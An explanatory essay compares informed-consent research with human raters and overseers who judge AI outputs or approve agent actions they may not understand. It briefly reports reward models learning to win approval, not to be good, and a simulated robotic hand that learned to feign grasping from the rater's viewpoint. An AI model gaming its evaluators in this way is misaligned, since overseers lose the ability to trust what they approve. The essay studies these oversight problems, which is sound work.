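# What research on informed consent shows about human raters who judge AI outputs they may not understand

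## Consenting to research and rating AI outputs

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in a study or receive a treatment, given after they have been told what it involves and have understood it. Codes of research ethics have required it since the 1940s, and since the 1960s researchers have tested how well participants understand what they sign. Developers of AI systems now depend on another kind of human approval. They pay people to compare a language model's answers, and they train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Other people approve or reject the actions that an AI system proposes while it works. These approvals take effect even if the person didn't understand what they were approving, a problem that consent researchers have long measured and tried to reduce. How far their findings apply to AI depends on how similar the two settings are.

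### The elements of informed consent

Discussions of consent usually separate information, comprehension and voluntariness, the three elements that a US national commission on research ethics named in the *Belmont Report* (1979).

Information, which most writers now call disclosure, is what the investigator tells the participant about the study: its purpose and procedures, its risks and expected benefits, any alternative treatments, and the right to ask questions and to withdraw. Comprehension is what the participant understands of this, and researchers measure it by testing participants rather than relying on what they claim to understand. Voluntariness means nobody has coerced the participant with a threat or swayed them with an excessive or improper reward.

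Modern rules on research consent have required participants to understand what they agree to from the start. *The Nuremberg Code* of 1947 came out of the trials of physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its opening article requires a participant to have "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" to make an enlightened decision, and gives whoever initiates, directs or engages in the experiment a personal duty to ascertain the quality of the consent. The Declaration of Helsinki followed in 1964. Its 2013 version, which Millum and Bromwich (2021) quote at length in *Informed Consent*, lets a physician seek consent only after ensuring that the person has understood the information. The World Medical Association's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* lists obtaining informed consent among the matters that the 2024 revision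 addressed.

The American commission also noted that an investigator can disclose everything and still spoil a participant's choice by presenting the facts in a rapid and disorganised way, allowing too little time, or cutting questions short. It held investigators responsible for making sure that participants had understood, and thought this obligation grew with the seriousness of the risk. It was much less firm about how to check understanding, saying that oral or written tests of comprehension might be suitable "on occasion".

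In practice, a signature has often taken the place of a test of comprehension. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) advises in its *Informed Consent FAQs* that a signed form alone is not an adequate consent process. But *Interactive Informed Consent*, a randomised comparison of interactive and paper forms, notes that nobody has to document comprehension before a participant signs, and that few do. *Exploring informed consent in HIV clinical trials*, a case study of trials in Uganda, found that researchers and volunteers alike regarded the signed form as a legal document that bound them to each other for the length of the trial. Volunteers did not mention the trial's objectives or procedures among their reasons for signing, and the form contained nothing about what the two sides had discussed.

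Consent forms have grown over the years, sometimes past 20 pages. *Informed Consent*, an article on participants' awareness, reports that they can include material that liability concerns require but that has no bearing on the patient's decision. *Evolution of informed consent in research* describes some forms as defensive documents that sponsors write to protect institutions. Unsurprisingly, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a review of studies of patients' comprehension, describes the level of understanding as limited.

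### How a rater's choice trains a model

A rater is a person whose judgement of AI outputs developers use to train or evaluate a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human ratings so that it predicts which output raters would prefer, then train another model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The process starts with a prompt. In *Lecture 2* of a 2026 course on the method, Lambert uses a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The language model produces two answers. One attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says vaguely that light interacts with the atmosphere and that it is basically physics. The rater picks the first. A rater who had never heard of Rayleigh scattering would also pick it, because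 it sounds specific. That rater might have picked it just as readily if it had the wavelengths reversed, and the recorded choice would be the same in every case.

Developers collect many such choices and fit the reward model to them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

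Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Training adjusts the reward model until it scores the answers that raters chose above the ones they rejected. A high score therefore predicts that raters would prefer an answer to its rivals, but it doesn't establish that the answer is correct.

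Then comes training against the reward model. The language model answers further prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built OpenAI's InstructGPT this way, after an initial round of training on answers that people had written. They hired about 40 contractors, whom they selected with a screening test. For each prompt a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons, and the reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all. The reward model stood in for the contractors throughout that stage, so any misjudgement it had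 picked up from them could spread to answers that none of them ever saw. (The developers did add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, to limit how hard training could push on the reward model's mistakes.)

A rater's choice also leaves out a good deal of information. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and that both can be wrong. Some early projects used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters who had no idea which answer was better still had to favor one. The developers then reduced each rating to a win or loss. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors to skip comparisons for which they lacked the expertise, a sensible rule that only works when contractors realize they lack it.

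Human ratings are no longer the only source of this signal. Where software can check answers, as with many mathematical problems, developers can automatically pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, and many teams use AI feedback in place of people. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no one outside the companies that make the latest models knows the balance between human and AI preference data in them. People still judge matters of taste and tone, which Lambert says in *Lecture 8* have no right answer. Developers also buy human work on tasks at the edge of what models can do, where raters may well be unable to tell whether an answer is right.

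### Approving an agent's actions

People also approve or reject an AI system's actions or work after training, while the system is in use. A person who does this is an overseer. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a command line, and it may stop to ask an overseer for permission before it acts.

Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete old build files and shows the command it will use. The overseer recognises the purpose but doesn't notice that the file path also includes a folder of customer records. The overseer approves the command, and it runs immediately. This is a false approval, the acceptance of a wrong or harmful output or action. Raters also give false approvals when they accept wrong answers, but a single bad rating is one comparison among thousands and affects users only through a later model.

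Consenting to research and rating AI outputs both get harder as AI systems improve. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems that know or produce more than people can check unaided. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup as a weaker but trusted judge evaluating a stronger, untrusted model with help from that model or others like it. In debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides before the judge. In self-critique, a model points out flaws in its own output. In recursive reward modelling, models already trained to predict human preferences supply feedback for training more capable ones. Evaluators who believe the system knows more than they do may simply defer to it, and a method helps only if it does better than deference.

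### Three ways an approval can fail

"The rater did not understand" can describe quite different events, and they call for different remedies.

A rater may judge an output without having read it, just as a patient may turn to the last page of a long consent form and sign it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) classes errors from limited time, attention or care separately, and notes that paying raters per example gives them a reason to cut corners. Some knowledge workers now pass their work to a chatbot.

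A person can also read everything and not understand it. A trial participant can read that a computer will assign the treatments at random and still believe that the doctor will choose the better one. Similarly, a rater can read every line of a program without working out what it does. More time or a stronger incentive to pay attention may not help, but a clearer explanation might. Comprehension tests are designed to detect this failure.

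In the remaining case, a person understands the content but cannot check whether it is true. Millum and Bromwich give the example of a consent form that describes headache after a lumbar puncture as rare, brief and treatable with over-the-counter medicine, when up to a third of patients get one. A participant could pass any test on that description and still be badly misinformed. Likewise, a rater may understand what dose a medical answer recommends but have no way of knowing whether it is safe. Sometimes the rater lacks information rather than expertise. Casper and colleagues cite a simulated robotic hand whose raters saw only flat images of a three-dimensional scene. Through training, the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping from that angle.

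Casper and colleagues consider careless errors and missing information tractable, since better methods could address them within RLHF. They consider two other problems fundamental: tasks too hard for people to evaluate even with full information and ample time, and outputs that mislead the evaluator. Consent researchers have mostly tested whether participants read and understand a text. They have had less reason to study whether participants can verify it, because consent rules require the investigator to disclose honestly and a review board to examine the study and its documents before anyone signs. Nobody expects patients to check the risk figures, but raters are often there to do that kind of checking, so passing a comprehension test meets only part of the job's requirements.

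### Where consent and rating differ

People give consent to something that will happen to them. In Millum and Bromwich's account, consent waives a right, which makes surgery permissible when it would otherwise be battery. An adult may agree or refuse for reasons that others find odd, and there is no correct answer against which to score the decision. Defective consent wrongs the participant even if the trial benefits them. Raters waive no right when they rate an output. Their rating is evidence about the output and is valuable for its accuracy, so a lucky guess is as useful in the training data as an informed judgement on the same item. A wrong rating mainly harms the people who later use the model. Where an output is objectively right or wrong, an auditor can score the rater's decision itself, whereas a consent researcher can score only the understanding behind a decision. Overseeing an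 AI agent is an intermediate case, because the overseer authorises an action, as a patient does, but the action usually affects someone else's files or money.

A consent form also stays fixed between approved revisions. HHS requires a review board to approve changes before investigators use them, except where a change removes an immediate hazard to participants. Sponsors may word a form to suit themselves, but no process rewrites it after every signature to make the next one more likely. RLHF does something similar to AI outputs by training the model to produce what raters approve of. Casper and colleagues observe that the reward model learns from human approval rather than an independent measure of what is good, so training can favor outputs that win approval without being good. This can happen without deception. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, and Ouyang and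 colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility. Developers also prefer to collect ratings on outputs from the current family of models and to repeat the exercise as the model changes. A test showing that raters could spot last month's errors may therefore be weak evidence that they can spot the errors that have survived since.

The other difference is that ratings can be pooled. In a trial, nine participants who understand what they agreed to cannot make up for a tenth who does not, because each consent covers one person's body. But if three raters each judge correctly 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is correct about 78% of the time, and with five raters the figure rises to about 84%. This calculation no longer holds if the raters share a misunderstanding. If the same fluent mistake misleads all three, the majority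 is wrong too, and their agreement makes the wrong judgment look more reliable than it is.

There is evidence that raters make shared errors of this kind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF treats ratings as measurements, on the assumption that each rater holds a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that raters' inconsistencies were skewed in particular directions, so averaging does not cancel them out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. These judgements were value-laden, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the problem is probably smaller for tasks with a clear difference in quality.

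Developers do not always pool different raters' judgments of the same outputs. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but to save money Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons. They pooled the judgments indirectly by fitting a single reward model to everyone's choices. When a person oversees an AI agent, there is often not even indirect pooling, because one person's approval can be enough for the agent to act.

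## Deciding what must be understood and what follows if it is not

Nobody takes in everything in a long consent form or a long AI answer, so a rule that people must understand what they approve needs a comprehension threshold, the minimum score that counts as understanding enough. Someone must also decide what happens to people who score below it. Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt worked on both problems with a panel of experts, using the case of consent to join a biobank, which stores blood or tissue samples and health information for later studies. The panel agreed on a threshold, then backed away from parts of it after learning how many people would fail.

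### How a panel set a threshold for biobank consent

Regulations list the topics a consent form must cover, but not which ones participants must understand. To decide this for biobanks, Beskow, Dombeck and colleagues (2015), in *Informed consent for biobanking*, used the Delphi method. Experts answer several rounds of surveys without meeting, and see the group's earlier answers before each new round. The study enrolled 51 people, including genome scientists, biobank managers, ethics specialists and community representatives, and 47 finished all three rounds.

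Panelists read a model consent form in 16 sections. For each section, they gave the least that a participant would have to say when asked to explain it in their own words. From the start, their instructions were to imagine a study coordinator who would compare the participant's reply with theirs, go over the section again if something was missing, and turn away anyone who still couldn't supply it.

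The first-round answers contained 238 pieces of information. The researchers carried forward the 84 that at least a fifth of the panel had mentioned, and 51 of those lost support in the second round. By the third round, almost every section had shrunk to one short statement. An interim version of the section on risks included the blood draw, the misuse of personal information and findings that could support harmful ideas about groups of people. The final version included only the risk that someone could get access to information about the participant. It reached 70% agreement, which the researchers had decided in advance to count as consensus, and most of the dissenters thought it required too little.

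The panel reached consensus on 15 of the 16 sections. For example, 96% agreed that it was enough for participants to know they should not expect to benefit, and 77% agreed that participants need not understand anything about the certificate of confidentiality, which limits when a biobank must hand over personal information. The panel did not reach consensus on the section about a US law against genetic discrimination. 53% accepted that participants need not understand anything about the law and 60% accepted that they should know it exists, so some panelists must have accepted both.

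One panelist feared that going clause by clause would produce too long a list. The worry is reasonable, because a participant had to get every point right and fourteen of the agreed sections contained something to understand. If 97% of people grasp each point, and their errors are independent, only about 65% will grasp all fourteen. In practice one person's mistakes tend to cluster, which raises that share, but a long list of easy points can still be hard to get entirely right.

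### What changed when the panel saw the failure rates

The researchers turned the panel's list into a quiz and gave it to a national sample of US adults. About a third still did not answer every question correctly after rereading the passages on the questions they had missed and trying again. Beskow and Weinfurt (2019), in *Exploring Understanding of "Understanding"*, then returned to the panel for a fourth round. They showed the panel how many people had failed each quiz item twice and asked whether those people should be allowed to enrol, be turned away, go through further review or face some other consequence.

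The panel kept its earlier view on many items. On others, more than 30% of respondents would now enrol people who had failed to understand information that at least 70% of the panel had earlier called essential. Many respondents chose further review, although the people in question had already been through one. Beskow and Weinfurt suspect this was partly a way to put off choosing between admission and refusal.

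The fourth round asked a different question from the earlier ones, so the loss of consensus does not simply mean that panelists changed their minds. A panelist can think a point essential and still hesitate to turn away a volunteer who missed it. But anyone who took the original instructions literally had already accepted excluding such volunteers. Many panelists seem not to have thought hard about exclusion until they could see how many people it would affect.

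Beskow and Weinfurt interviewed about half the panel afterwards. Many interviewees described the figures as a reality check, and one said, "We all kinda backed down." Some had assumed that anyone could understand so short a list, a factual error that data can correct. Others decided that a point so many people missed could not be very important. That doesn't follow, because the risk of a privacy breach is the same whether 5% or 40% of participants fail to understand it. A few interviewees resisted this reasoning and used the figures only as a guide to what needed better explanation.

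More than three quarters of the interviewees supported some threshold for comprehension, and most wanted a low one for biobanking. Yet about half would still enrol people who failed to meet it, including roughly a third of those who supported having one. They disagreed even about the blood draw. One said staff probably shouldn't put a needle into someone who doesn't understand that this will happen, while another would explain it again and then not pursue it further. All of them thought comprehension mattered more in a late-stage trial of a cancer drug, but nearly all kept the same position on whether to exclude people who failed. Beskow and Weinfurt call these proportions preliminary, and the interviewees sometimes contradicted themselves.

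They advise study teams to find out how many potential participants would meet various thresholds before choosing one, because the figures may strongly influence where people set it. A team that skips this step may end up reconsidering its threshold while volunteers wait. The figures also show which passages need rewriting. In consent research, the number of people turned away is a legitimate consideration, since each exclusion denies a willing person a place and leaves the study with one fewer participant. The risk is that teams will lower the threshold to whatever level people already reach.

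### Requirement or aspiration

Beskow and Weinfurt tentatively suggest that understanding may be better seen as an ethical aspiration than as a requirement. If it is a requirement, consent without it is invalid and the researcher may not enrol the person. If it is an aspiration, researchers must work towards it but may enrol a willing person who does not fully understand.

The case for aspiration owes much to the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan. Many trial participants have the therapeutic misconception, meaning they confuse the aims of research with the aims of medical care. Sreenivasan (2007) argues in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* that if this misunderstanding makes their consent invalid, investigators would have to stop many otherwise ethical studies. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, sets out an earlier version of the argument.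 A rule with such serious moral consequences needs a strong justification, and the obvious one is that understanding lets people protect their own interests. That justification no longer applies when an independent committee has approved a trial in which the expected benefits to the participant alone outweigh the risks, because the participant's medical interests are then safe even if the participant misjudges that balance.

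Bromwich replies that this argument makes no additional trials acceptable. Even a comparison of two accepted treatments usually adds blood draws, scans or biopsies that carry some risk and serve only the research. In the few studies that add nothing, participants have no misconception when they believe their care is aimed at their own good. The argument also doesn't extend to low-risk research in general, because such research does not fully protect the participant's interests. Bromwich also rejects Sreenivasan's suggestion that ignorant consent to such a trial should be treated the same as ignorant refusal. A person who refuses a procedure out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody has violated their rights, whereas a person who consents in ignorance undergoes a bodily intrusion they never properly authorised.

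Millum and Bromwich address how much a person has to understand by separating what a researcher must disclose from what a participant must understand. In one of their cases, a researcher knows of two risks of a drug, discloses both and adds that there may be others. The participant understands all this and agrees, and the consent is valid. If the researcher also knew of a third risk and kept quiet about it, the consent would be invalid, even though the participant would have understood the same facts, because withholding the risk would give the researcher control over the decision. The researcher must therefore disclose whatever they know, have reason to think relevant and judge that the participant would reasonably expect to hear.

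Valid consent requires a much narrower understanding. People must understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are permitting. A patient who mishears a request to draw blood as a question about the traffic, and says yes, has not consented. By this standard, a biobank donor must know that staff will take blood and keep it for research, but can give valid consent without understanding the privacy risk.

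This may seem too lenient. Millum and Bromwich consider Billy, a man about to join an early trial of a brain implant for epilepsy. He stares out of the window, barely skims the form and asks no questions. He may know that surgeons will open his skull and put something inside, which is enough for valid consent, yet enrolling him seems wrong. They explain this by a separate duty to help people make good decisions, which becomes stronger as the stakes rise. This duty gives researchers a reason to test Billy's understanding and helps explain why so many biobank panelists were willing to be lenient.

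Other arguments for admitting people who don't understand appeal to respect. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer discuss participants who have received adequate information about a favourable trial but still believe that the doctor will choose their treatment. In a passage that appears in PRIM&R's *Informed consent, fair transaction and fond remembrance*, they write that it "seems disrespectful" not to recognise their consent as valid. Some of Beskow and Weinfurt's interviewees felt the same about volunteers who say they have heard enough. Others saw no need for every donor to understand a low-risk biobank well, because a review board and an oversight committee provided other safeguards.

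Supporters of requiring understanding worry about leaving it as an aspiration that nobody enforces. "If we're going to get consent, it ought to mean something," one interviewee said. Koch (2024), in *Reimagining Informed Consent*, sees this problem in American medical law. A patient's claim depends on what the physician disclosed, so physicians disclose too much and later produce the signed form as proof. Koch would keep the disclosure rules but also make the patient's own understanding of the risks, benefits and alternatives an element of a claim.

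Millum and Bromwich's narrow requirement is hard to dispute, since without it the person has not agreed to anything. Above that minimum, a duty that grows with the stakes fits most of the cases better than a single rule. The panel's discomfort is weaker evidence, because people often hesitate to enforce a rule against a sympathetic individual even when they think the rule is right.

### Which arguments apply to raters

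The argument from autonomy does not apply to factual ratings, because someone who gives a rating, unlike someone who gives consent, does not waive a right. An operator who discards a rating of a drug dose because the rater can't judge doses has not overruled anyone's decision about their own life. The operator still owes the rater pay and fair treatment, but does not have to include the rating in the training data.

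Sreenivasan's argument about what strict standards would sacrifice is also weaker for raters. A drug trial can produce sound results even if its participants misunderstand randomisation, because their blood pressure or tumour size doesn't depend on what they believe. Excluding them would therefore lose useful evidence. When a rater misunderstands an answer, the misunderstanding directly affects the measurement, so strict standards take time and money but may not exclude any useful evidence.

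Questions of taste are different because the developer wants to measure the rater's reaction, such as whether they find an answer cold or patronising, and a rater can dislike an answer without being able to explain why. Excluding everyone who finds the content difficult could also remove the readers who most need plain answers. On contested values, such as how a model should discuss assisted dying, exclusion could also be unfair. People who will live with the model have some claim to influence it, and a demanding comprehension test could exclude less educated people, much as literacy tests once did at polling stations. This claim is weaker than a patient's right over their own body, and it doesn't cover factual mistakes within a value judgement. If someone rejects an answer on assisted dying because they misread what it proposes, their rating doesn't reflect a view on the actual proposal.

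Even ratings of taste require a minimum understanding similar to the one Millum and Bromwich set for consent. A rater must know that they are giving a rating, how to record it, and what they are rating. If someone thinks 1 is the best score when the instructions make it the worst, their scores mean the reverse of what they intended and do not express an unusual preference.

The panelists relied on other protections, so their reasoning applies to raters only where such protections exist. A biobank's oversight committee does its work whether or not a donor understands the form. Raters are often part of the protection themselves, and an operator who excuses their ignorance because the errors will be caught later needs to be able to name the person or check that will catch them. An overseer who approves a coding agent's changes in a copy of the files, with backups, needs to understand less than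 one who approves the same changes on a live system. Bromwich's contrast between ignorant consent and ignorant refusal also applies roughly to overseers, because refusing a harmless action usually causes some delay, while approving a harmful one may do lasting damage. The contrast does not apply when a rater must choose between two answers, because rejecting one means preferring the other.

### Thresholds for one medical answer

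Suppose a user with a heavy cold asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) an adult can take in a day, and whether a cold-and-flu drink is all right as well. The model replies kindly that the limit is two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day, at least four hours apart, and that a hot cold-and-flu drink will help too. The dose is the usual adult maximum. The advice about the drink is dangerous, because many of these drinks contain paracetamol and would take the user over the limit. The answer also omits that some people, including those with liver disease or a low body weight, may need a lower dose.

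A rater could reasonably give this answer full marks for tone without knowing that it is unsafe. A single threshold for "understanding the answer" would either exclude people who can judge its tone or admit people who cannot judge its truth. The table therefore sets a separate threshold for each judgement, with illustrative marks.

| Judgement | What the rater must grasp | Threshold | Consequence of falling short |
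|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Who is asking, which end of the scale is better, and that accuracy has its own score | Correct answers to every practice question about the task and the scale; no medical test | Explain the instructions again, and leave out the tone scores until the rater can use the scale |
| Completeness | What the user needs to know before taking a dose: the daily limit, the gap between doses, other products containing the drug, and who should take less | With a checklist to hand, finds at least 9 of 10 omissions planted by a pharmacist | Keep the tone scores, leave out the completeness scores, and pass the answer to another rater |
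| Truth | Whether the dose is right and the combination safe, and how to confirm both in a drug reference | Catches at least 29 of 30 dangerous errors planted by a pharmacist, without rejecting more than a few sound answers | Leave out the truth scores and send the answer to a pharmacist |

The truth test has to be fairly long. If it contained only ten dangerous errors and required a perfect score, a rater who misses one such error in ten would still pass about 35% of the time. With thirty errors that falls to about 4%, but the test would then fail about 45% of the raters who miss only one error in fifty. Allowing a single miss in thirty passes about 88% of these careful raters and 18% of the weaker ones. An operator who finds 18% too many will need a longer test. (The limit on rejecting sound answers is there because a rater who rejected everything would catch every error.)

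Failing a test affects only the type of score it covers, so a rater who fails the test on judging truth can still rate tone. This only works if the operator collects the scores separately. If a rater who has passed only the tone test gives one overall preference between two medical answers, that preference also counts as a judgment about which is safer, whatever the instructions say.

The operator should write down the thresholds and consequences before seeing any results. Otherwise, if only two of forty raters pass the truth test and a deadline is close, the operator will be tempted to decide that the cold-and-flu drink was a minor point. The biobank panel's instructions had included exclusion from the start, which suggests that stating a consequence in advance isn't enough. It would also help to record what the operator may change after a poor result, such as the instructions, the reference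 material or the number of pharmacists to hire. A pilot of the kind Beskow and Weinfurt recommend can then inform those choices, and can justify relaxing the completeness threshold if the planted omissions turn out to be trivial. The operator should lower the truth threshold only if a mistake proves less harmful than assumed. If nobody available can meet that threshold, the operator has to find another way to check the answer.

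## Choosing a test of understanding

The number of people who meet a comprehension threshold depends partly on the test. In South Africa, the HIV/AIDS Vaccines Ethics Group tested the same 59 people's understanding of HIV vaccine trials in four ways. All of them had attended information sessions, and 92% had finished high school. According to aidsmap's *HIV vaccine trials*, 86% rated their own understanding as adequate, and 82% showed adequate understanding on a true/false checklist. The figure fell to 69% when they had to explain the trials as if to a friend, and to 67% when they had to say what should happen in invented situations, such as a volunteer wanting to leave.

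Some people who passed the checklist had serious misunderstandings. One passed the part on placebos, which contain no active drug, but then explained that the placebo and the vaccine both protect. A volunteer who believes this may take risks they would otherwise avoid. An HIV vaccine can also produce antibodies that make an uninfected person test positive. Another participant passed the part on these false positives but, when the researchers asked for an explanation of such a result, said it meant the volunteer had been unfaithful.

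### Perceived and actual understanding

Staff in clinical trials usually judge subjectively whether a volunteer has understood. *Making a decision about trial participation* describes the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire as probably the most widely used validated measure. Researchers in Boston developed it for cancer trials and used it in a survey published in 2001. The first part has 20 questions on the elements of consent that US regulations require, which give a knowledge score from 0 to 100. One item states that all the treatments in the trial are standard for the patient's type of cancer, and patients can agree, disagree or say they are unsure. In the second part, patients rate how well they understood 14 aspects of the trial, which gives a separate score for perceived understanding, also from 0 to 100.

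The researchers sent the questionnaire to 287 patients who had recently joined trials, and 207 replied, typically about two weeks after consenting. The average knowledge score was 78, and the median score for perceived understanding was 89. The 11-point gap is hard to interpret because one score comes from answers about facts and the other from ratings on a five-point scale. The correlation between the scores, which was only 0.25, is more informative. Patients' ranking on one score accounted for about 6% of the variation in their ranking on the other. The clinicians who had obtained consent were no better at judging patients' understanding, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.23 with the knowledge scores.

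A respectable average score can also hide a serious gap in understanding. Although 90% of these patients were satisfied with the consent process, 70% did not recognise that the treatment they were testing was unproven.

Asking people whether they understand takes seconds, and a few of the biobank experts whom Beskow and Weinfurt interviewed would accept the answer as sufficient. But a rater's claim to have understood is weak evidence that they did. An admission that they are lost is probably still worth acting on, since few people have a motive to invent it.

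### Writing a quiz

Quizzes are easy to give to large numbers of people. Chaisson, Kass and colleagues analysed 5,555 true/false quizzes from one tuberculosis trial in Botswana (*Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants*, 2011). Most of the effort goes into writing questions that people interpret as intended.

Beskow's team turned the biobank panel's statements into 21 true/false items, which appear in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *True/False Comprehension Assessment for Biobanking*. The team wrote a separate item for each point in a statement. The panel's statement about leaving the biobank, for example, became one item on the right to leave and another on samples already in use, which the biobank cannot get back. The team also wrote an alternate version of each item for people who got the first one wrong. The alternate had the opposite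 correct answer, so switching from "true" to "false" or the reverse would be wrong again. For example, someone who wrongly answered "false" to the statement that the biobank would collect information from their medical records next saw a statement that it would not, for which "false" was the correct answer.

Beskow and Weinfurt report that the team then refined the items through about 60 cognitive interviews, in which people typically explain how they interpret a question and reach an answer. Unlike a score, these interviews can reveal that someone has the right idea but misread the item, or chose the right answer for a bad reason.

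In the Botswana trial, one English item said that the medicine carried a very small chance of liver damage, but the Setswana version said that it would help protect the liver. Participants who knew about the risk correctly answered "false", and their answers did not match the answer key. The researchers found the mistake only after they began analysing the results, when they asked eight people fluent in both languages to translate suspect items back into English. Five of the eight also read the Setswana phrase for "sugar pill" as "diabetes pill".

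Ambiguity can have the same effect even without translation. In the Boston survey, patients assigned to standard treatment seem to have read two questions about the trial as a whole as questions about their own treatment. The answers that lost them marks may have been right about their own care.

The answer key needs testing too. When 61 of the Boston clinicians answered the knowledge questions themselves, fewer than half agreed that the main reason for clinical trials is to benefit future patients, the answer marked correct in the key. If so many experts miss an answer, either they share the misconception the question is meant to detect or the question is poor, and whoever wrote the quiz should find out which before marking anyone else.

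Another weakness is that people could answer some of the biobank items without reading the form. Few would believe a statement that a biobank will do nothing to protect their privacy, for example. A later version, Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Multiple Choice Comprehension Assessment for Biobanking*, combines eight true/false questions with seven that have three options, and its developers refined it through another 41 cognitive interviews. In one question, people choose whether there is no chance, a small chance or a big chance that someone could get access to a participant's information. The wrong answers distinguish people who trust the biobank too much from people who are needlessly alarmed.

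### Correcting for guessing

A person who knows nothing still has a 50% chance of getting a true/false item right. With three, four or five options the chance is 33%, 25% or 20%, as the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials points out. To allow for this, suppose that a share k of the people know the answer and that everyone else guesses, with a chance g of being right. The share who answer correctly, p, is then

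p = k + (1 − k)g

and solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

If 75% of people answer an item correctly, the formula implies that 50% know the answer if the item is true/false, and 67% if it has four options.

The correction applies to a group and cannot identify which individuals were lucky. In the Botswana trial, volunteers had to get 16 of the 20 items right to enrol. Someone who knew 12 answers and guessed the other eight would have had about a 64% chance of passing.

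The formula also assumes that people who don't know the answer guess at random. Minnies, Hawkridge and colleagues (2008) found a clear exception in *Evaluation of the quality of informed consent in a vaccine field trial*. They asked South African mothers how they and their babies would benefit from a study that involved taking the babies' blood. Only 37% correctly answered that there were no immediate benefits, while 51% thought the study would protect the baby against tuberculosis and 12% expected better treatment at clinics. With three options, the correction implies that only 5% of the mothers knew the answer. But random guessers would have split evenly between the two wrong answers, so many of the mothers evidently believed that the study offered protection. This was an understandable mistake, since the study was part of a larger vaccine trial. If everyone who chose the least popular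 answer was guessing, and guesses were spread evenly across the three options, then about 25% of the mothers knew the answer and 39% held the false belief.

An "I don't know" option gives people an alternative to guessing, but some of their right answers may still be guesses. Kasperbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Biobank Consent into a Healthcare Setting*, added this option to 11 items from Beskow's quiz. The first 114 biobank donors they analysed got 53% of the answers right and 25% wrong, and chose "I don't know" for the other 22%. If all the wrong answers were unlucky guesses, there should have been about as many lucky ones, which leaves 28% of answers that reflected knowledge. If all the wrong answers were sincere misconceptions, that figure could be as high as 53%. The quiz alone can't show where in that range the true figure lies, but asking some of the donors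 to explain their answers might.

### Open questions, vignettes and teach-back

Guessing may explain much of the difference between closed and open tests. For *Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures* (2014), MacQueen, Chen and colleagues read a mock consent form for an HIV prevention trial to 80 women in Tanzania. They randomly assigned half the women to true/false items and half to open questions on the same 39 points. One true/false item stated that the study staff would know who received which pill. In the open version, the interviewer asked how women would be chosen to get the drug, then who would know which pill a woman was taking.

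The women averaged 32.4 points on the true/false items and 23.8 on the open questions. Correcting the first figure for guessing reduces it to about 26, so chance could account for roughly three quarters of the gap. Both groups then rated how easy each point was to understand, and on average called 33 or 34 of the 39 easy. But the interviewers had just read out an accurate statement of each point, so a woman who had got one wrong earlier could honestly call it easy.

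An open question shows what a person can say without a hint, but people don't mention everything they know. The gap between open and true/false scores was especially wide for the trial's benefits, where one open question and a few follow-ups had to cover eight points. Women asked the open question mentioned an average of 3.6 points, while those given true/false items got 6.6 right. On the voluntary nature of the trial, where each of the three points had its own open question, women given the open questions scored slightly higher, at 2.4 against 2.2. This suggests that some of the poor results came from asking for a long list. MacQueen and colleagues add that cultural or gender norms may have made some women reticent, and that there is no definitive measure to check either format against.

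Open questions also take longer, and someone has to decide whether each reply covers the point. Vignettes, the invented situations in the South African study, have similar drawbacks and also require a realistic case. They test whether a person can use what they have learned, but a reply may instead reflect the person's experience. For example, someone who predicts that a clinic will treat a volunteer worse for leaving a trial may know that the consent form promises otherwise but not believe it.

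Later work on HIV vaccine trials combined the formats. *Training trial staff in the use of a mixed method assessment* (Mbogua, Mebrahtu and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool that uses true/false questions for simpler concepts and open scenarios for complex ones. Mbogua and colleagues think true/false forms most likely measure only memory. *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding (AoU) tool for AIDS vaccine trials* (Lindegger, Quayle and colleagues, 2012) reports on a pilot of such a tool. Lindegger and colleagues note that closed tests can be difficult for people with little schooling or experience of tests. A low score may therefore sometimes reflect trouble with the format. On the whole, though, they concluded that closed questions inflated volunteers' apparent understanding, and that the two kinds of score were not readily interchangeable.

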